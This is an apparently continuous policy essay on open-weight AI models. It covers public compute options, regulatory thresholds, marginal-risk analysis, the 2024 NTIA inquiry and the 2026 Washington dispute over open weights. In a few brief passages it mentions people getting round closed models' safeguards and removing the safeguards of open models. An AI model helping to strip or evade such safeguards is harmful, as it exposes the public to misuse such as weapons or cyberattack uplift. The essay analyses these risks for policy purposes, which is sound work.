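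Slater also described publishers' worries that AI companies' crawlers cost websites money and that readers who get an answer from a chatbot never visit the site. Even Wikimedia, which gives its content away, has to pay for servers and needs some visitors to become contributors. He hoped a technical standard would let sites state what AI crawlers may do, much as robots.txt does for search engines.

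That remedy weakens his argument about start-ups. Slater accepts that sites can opt out of training and sell access to paywalled material. If they do, the most useful new data will go to whoever can pay, even if courts call all training fair use. Copyright exceptions help newcomers mainly with the large stock of older and unmanaged work.

### Public options

The second proposal was for governments to provide some of the inputs themselves. Slater and Masiello described a plan for a public pool of data and public supercomputers. They also noted that the start-up Stability AI wanted a public foundation model for universities, small businesses and government. Britain had already committed £100 million, and the United States was planning a national AI research resource.

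Switzerland has since built something close to this. Its public universities and national supercomputing centre trained Apertus, a model with 70 billion weights, and released the weights, data and code. According to *Apertus* (2025), the main run took about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million at $2 an hour, or about four times BLOOM's grant. A new version followed in October 2026. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), its developers were allocated 9 million chip-hours, and the logged training runs used about 2 million.

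The obstacles were technical as well as financial. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the team had to clear storage bottlenecks and stabilise the network before a scientific supercomputer could train a model of that size. Engineers from Nvidia and the computer maker HPE helped write the paper. A country with a public option of this kind doesn't have to accept Meta's design choices, though it still depends on Nvidia's chips.

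Tan and colleagues think such projects stop too early. They argue that weights are "inert" until somebody pays for the computers to run them, the further training that makes them useful and the staff to keep a service running. They want public money for all of this, under institutions that answer to the public. Slater and Masiello had focused on who could build a model, and were encouraged that people were running LLaMA on phones.

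The Mozilla survey supports Tan and colleagues' view of where the difficulty lies. Of developers who used open models, 51% had them in production, compared with 63% for closed models, and SlashData found that performance did not explain the gap. Yet companies can now rent open models cheaply from many hosts. Tan and colleagues reply that a host can change its terms and a developer can stop releasing models. Those risks are a good reason for governments to provide a fallback, but a weaker reason for them to pay everyone's running costs. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Meta would gain if the public paid to run its models.

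### Rules that small developers can meet

Third, Slater and Masiello proposed that regulation be "proportionate and tailored" enough not to keep newcomers out. They mentioned that a government could exempt developers below some threshold from certain rules, or keep the rules for everyone and help developers comply.

An exemption places little burden on anyone, but it requires a numerical threshold. When the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, the European Commission used 10^23 calculations in training as a rough lower limit, and the law presumed "systemic risk", with extra duties, above 10^25. EngGPT2's developers estimated that its training took 5.7 × 10^22 calculations, which is below both thresholds. Apertus, at 6.7 × 10^24, falls between them, and Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, is far above both.

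These thresholds separate the three models sensibly today, but they are based on the model rather than its maker. They therefore exempt a giant company's small model while covering a university consortium's large one. Epoch AI also concluded that, over time, regulators using such thresholds would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the limit.

Helping developers comply, rather than exempting some of them, avoids the problem of where to draw the line. It also fits better with the rest of what Slater and Masiello wrote, because they wanted small and open developers to build in safe design and to be "subject to adequate oversight". But they did not say what the help would be or who would pay for it.

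## Marginal risk and the US inquiry into open weights

Slater and Masiello's proposals concern who can afford to build a model, but by late 2023 the US government was considering whether developers should be free to publish the weights of a powerful model at all. Defenders of openness mostly responded with the idea of marginal risk. No known text by Slater uses the term, but several of his published positions are consistent with the idea.

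### What marginal risk measures

Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and colleagues set out the idea of marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (February 2024). Some people will use an open model to do harm, just as some use search engines and telephones to do harm. A government learns very little from that fact alone. It needs to know the marginal risk, which is how much harm the release adds to what people can already do with closed models and existing technology.

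Kapoor and colleagues broke the estimate of marginal risk into steps. The analyst names a specific threat, such as voice-cloning scams, and works out how common it would be without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add and judges how hard that is to defend against. Earlier studies of misuse had mostly covered different parts of this sequence, so they could not establish how large the marginal risk was.

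Suppose attempts to cause some kind of harm succeed 10% of the time with search engines and textbooks, and 13% of the time with a newly released open model. The marginal risk of the release is the difference, 3 percentage points, or 30 more successes in 1,000 attempts. A government might tolerate that increase if the harm is a crude scam but not if it is an epidemic.

The answer changes with the baseline. Suppose people already have a closed model, whose safeguards they sometimes get round, and an open model from last year. These numbers are invented too:

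| Baseline | Success rate before the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks | 10% | 3 points |
| Existing closed model | 12% | 1 point |
| Last year's open model | 12.5% | 0.5 points |

A critic of the release can cite 3 points and a supporter half a point, and both have done the sum correctly.

A success rate also leaves out people who would never have tried without the model. If 100 people a year tried with the old tools, 10 would succeed. If a free, unmonitored model raised the success rate to 13% and attracted another 100 people, 26 of the 200 would succeed. Of the 16 additional successes, only 3 would come from the original group's better odds, and the other 13 would come from people who wouldn't otherwise have tried.

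### The NTIA inquiry

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to consult the public on "dual-use" foundation models with widely available weights. The order used that term for models with tens of billions of weights that could seriously threaten security, such as by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by automating cyberattacks. Late in 2023, more than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, in which they called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could protect society.

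The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, handled the inquiry. It published a request for comment in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February and accepted responses until 27 March. On 29 February, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 40 people who worked on openness in AI. They thought comparing the marginal risk of open and closed systems was a promising way to make the debate more rigorous, according to Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024).

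On 25 March, 23 organisations and 24 academics, Kapoor among them, sent the Commerce Secretary a joint letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). They asked the government to act only on clear evidence of marginal risk. For example, they said that anyone claiming open models help disinformation campaigns should first check how easily a campaign could use a closed image generator or Photoshop instead. They also thought the amount of computing used to train a model was a poor guide to its risk.

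The signers conceded that openness could make some risks worse, but they preferred that governments enforce laws against specific harms. They also pointed to ways governments could intervene after a model's release, such as checking people who order biological sequences. They warned that broad export controls on weights might violate the constitutional protection of free speech, because American courts had treated publishing encryption code as speech.

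NTIA received 332 comments, and those who discussed marginal risk generally supported using it. Its report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), came out in July. The agency counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- It is greater with the weights widely available than with the same kind of model closed.
- It is greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines.
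- It goes beyond the risk from open models that developers have already released.

NTIA considered the last condition most relevant to restrictions on release, since a restriction can do little about weights that people already have. In the invented example, a risk has to meet all three conditions, so only the last half point would count. But NTIA added that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

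NTIA found that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with weapons than information already on the internet. It thought the marginal risk of cyberattacks was unclear, and that the largest near-term effect might be on phishing and other ways of tricking people. It also counted marginal benefits, such as using open models to find and fix security flaws. It would not say whether the risks or the benefits were greater overall.

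Much of the uncertainty came from the evidence. Researchers mostly study released models, so they may find proof of a danger only when it is too late to withhold the weights. NTIA therefore recommended no restrictions for now, but wanted the government to collect evidence, test open and closed models, and keep the option of restricting some weights later. It also advised watching the best closed models for early warning, because it expected open ones to match them "within months or years". The gap in cyber capabilities is now a matter of months, which leaves little time to notice a danger, agree on a response and carry it out.

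NTIA's report followed the order's definition and left out models with fewer than 10 billion weights, even though the agency knew people were using such models to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. Most of the open models people download are also below that size.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still supported open weights, and went further than NTIA by encouraging developers to release open models. The evidence on risk has changed more than the policy. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. The best open models have since passed Claude Opus 4 in general ability. That doesn't prove they give the same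 help with weapons, but NTIA's reassuring 2024 finding no longer describes the models people can download.

### Slater's part in the debate

Neither Slater nor Proteus Strategies signed the March letter or appears on the Columbia Convening's list of participants, and neither is known to have submitted a filing to the NTIA inquiry. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, where he used to work, signed the letter, as did Creative Commons, which helped run the workshops on the books commons. Their signatures are not evidence of his own view.

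Slater's published work fits the marginal-risk approach in some ways. He and Masiello rejected sweeping conclusions about open models, and their call for "proportionate and tailored" regulation is close to the letter's request for tailored responses to well-defined risks. Like the letter's signers, they thought outside scrutiny could help people find harms, and they did not ask for open developers to be exempt from oversight.

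Their suggestion of exempting developers below a threshold fits less well, because marginal risk depends on what a model can do and what people can already get elsewhere. A company with 30 staff could release a model as dangerous as one from Alibaba. An exemption would need to depend on the model's capability, or at least leave the most serious risks under the general rules.

Because the 2023 essay sets safety aside, Slater has not said which baseline he would use, how much added risk would justify holding a model back, or who should test it. He also hasn't said who should pay when someone uses an open model to cause harm.

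Slater's remarks on copyright in the 2026 a16z interview hint at his view of liability. If someone uses a model to make an infringing film, he considers the user its maker. He expects courts to hold the developer responsible only sometimes, depending on whether it knew about the infringement, contributed to it or profited from it. He thinks courts may also ask what the developer did to prevent infringement, such as removing duplicate works from the training data or filtering the model's output.

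This approach is harder to apply to open weights. Removing duplicates from the training data affects every copy of the model, but a developer cannot make people who run their own copies keep an output filter. A court could excuse the developer because it had no control over the user, or blame it for giving up that control. Slater was discussing copyright, and did not say which outcome he would prefer if someone used a model in a cyberattack.

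### The case for more caution

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, made an early case for caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that openness had brought large benefits but thought some future models might be too dangerous to release openly. For those models, they suggested pursuing many of the same benefits in other ways, such as giving vetted researchers access or widening access in stages.

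Their argument is strong largely because nobody can recall released weights, whereas a developer that wrongly keeps a model closed can still publish it later. This is a reason to wait when the danger is uncertain. But waiting deprives researchers and businesses of a model they would have used, and it prevents very little harm if a competitor releases something equally capable in the meantime. The argument is therefore strongest for a model that would be the first openly available one with a dangerous ability.

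People can also remove an open model's safeguards, so a fair estimate of marginal risk should compare an open model without its safeguards to a closed model whose safeguards work some of the time. An analyst who tests both models only as their developers supplied them will probably underestimate the difference.

Researchers are trying to make the protections harder to remove. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper called this perhaps the most important use of safeguards research and warned that 2026 would be a very big year for open-weight models and their risks. The British government's AI Security Institute thinks developers can meaningfully reduce the risks, especially by combining several measures, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* offers no method that guarantees safety.

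The baseline can also drift upwards. In the invented example, if five open models come out in a row and each adds 3 percentage points, the success rate rises from 10% to 25%. A government that blocks any release adding 5 points or more would approve all five, though together they add 15.

Measuring every model against the original 10% would show the total increase in risk, but it would exaggerate what blocking the fifth model could achieve. Anyone refused the fifth could still download the fourth, which succeeds 22% of the time, so the ban would prevent an increase of at most 3 percentage points. If a foreign developer released an equivalent model, the ban would prevent almost nothing. NTIA made a similar point about unilateral American restrictions in 2024, and it is stronger now that Chinese developers lead in open models. Governments need the total to decide how much to spend on defences,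 and the latest increase to decide whether a restriction's benefits outweigh its harms.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. In *Beyond the Binary* (2026), it proposed a tiered system that would require developers to assess risks rigorously and demonstrate safety to earn a more open release. This would put more of the burden of proof on developers than the March 2024 letter, whose signers wanted evidence before any restriction.

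Europe cannot impose such tiers on every developer whose models Europeans download. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* therefore combines them with defences against misuse of models that Europe does not control. It also proposes directing some of the EU's roughly €2 trillion a year in public purchasing to European developers of open models. Slater and Masiello also wanted governments to support alternatives, but the think tank wants support paired with defences because a single serious misuse could discredit openness altogether.

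### The dispute of 2026

The debate over open weights resumed in Washington in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. The administration was also weighing sanctions on Chinese developers over distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics such as the White House adviser David Sacks saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules would protect the largest companies from competitors.

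Two days later, 25 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers lose control of released models, but argued against prohibition. They said that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked the government for shared datasets and for computing power for start-ups and researchers, and urged it to avoid premature restrictions. These requests overlap with Slater and Masiello's 2023 proposals. The signers also defended distillation as a normal technique, but accepted targeted action against unlawful copying.

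Google and OpenAI signed that weekend after first staying out, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The August version of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists more than 250 organisations, but not Anthropic.

Amodei replied on 27 July in a post for Anthropic. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He acknowledged that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would do nothing about criminals or hostile governments. He proposed tighter controls on chips going to China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

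Amodei did not accept that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The letter's example came from cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw as soon as a model finds it. Both could be right about their own example. Kapoor and colleagues asked analysts to examine one threat at a time because a benefit in cybersecurity is little evidence of one in biology.

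Like the signers of the March 2024 letter, Amodei wanted evidence to decide whether open models add risk. But the signers would let developers release models until someone showed a marginal risk, while Amodei would require tests before release. His approach deals better with the problem NTIA identified, that proof may arrive only after the weights have been released. But it depends on tests that can detect the danger, and on an authority that does not use them to keep out competitors. Amodei also said that testing would have to be global to work, with China taking part.

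The US government has not built even the domestic part of such a system. The administration has a voluntary safety review for AI models, but it apparently leaves out open-weight ones, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. If so, officials are not collecting half the evidence they need to compare open models with closed ones.

In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but warned that restricting access could favour large AI companies and still fail to stop sophisticated attackers. It recommended basing rules on capability, risk and what regulators can enforce, instead of on openness alone. Amodei's testing proposal partly follows this approach by exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and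 universities. The exemption would also address much of Slater and Masiello's concern about newcomers, though a start-up that built a highly capable model would still face the cost of testing.

Slater has made no known statement on the July letter or Anthropic's proposals, and Proteus Strategies did not sign the letter. One of his arguments in the a16z interview bears on distillation. He objected to website owners using terms of service to forbid uses of public information that copyright law allows. Developers of closed models also use their terms of service to stop customers from training competing models on the models' answers. But Slater was discussing information on the open web, and a closed model's answers are available only through an account with its developer.
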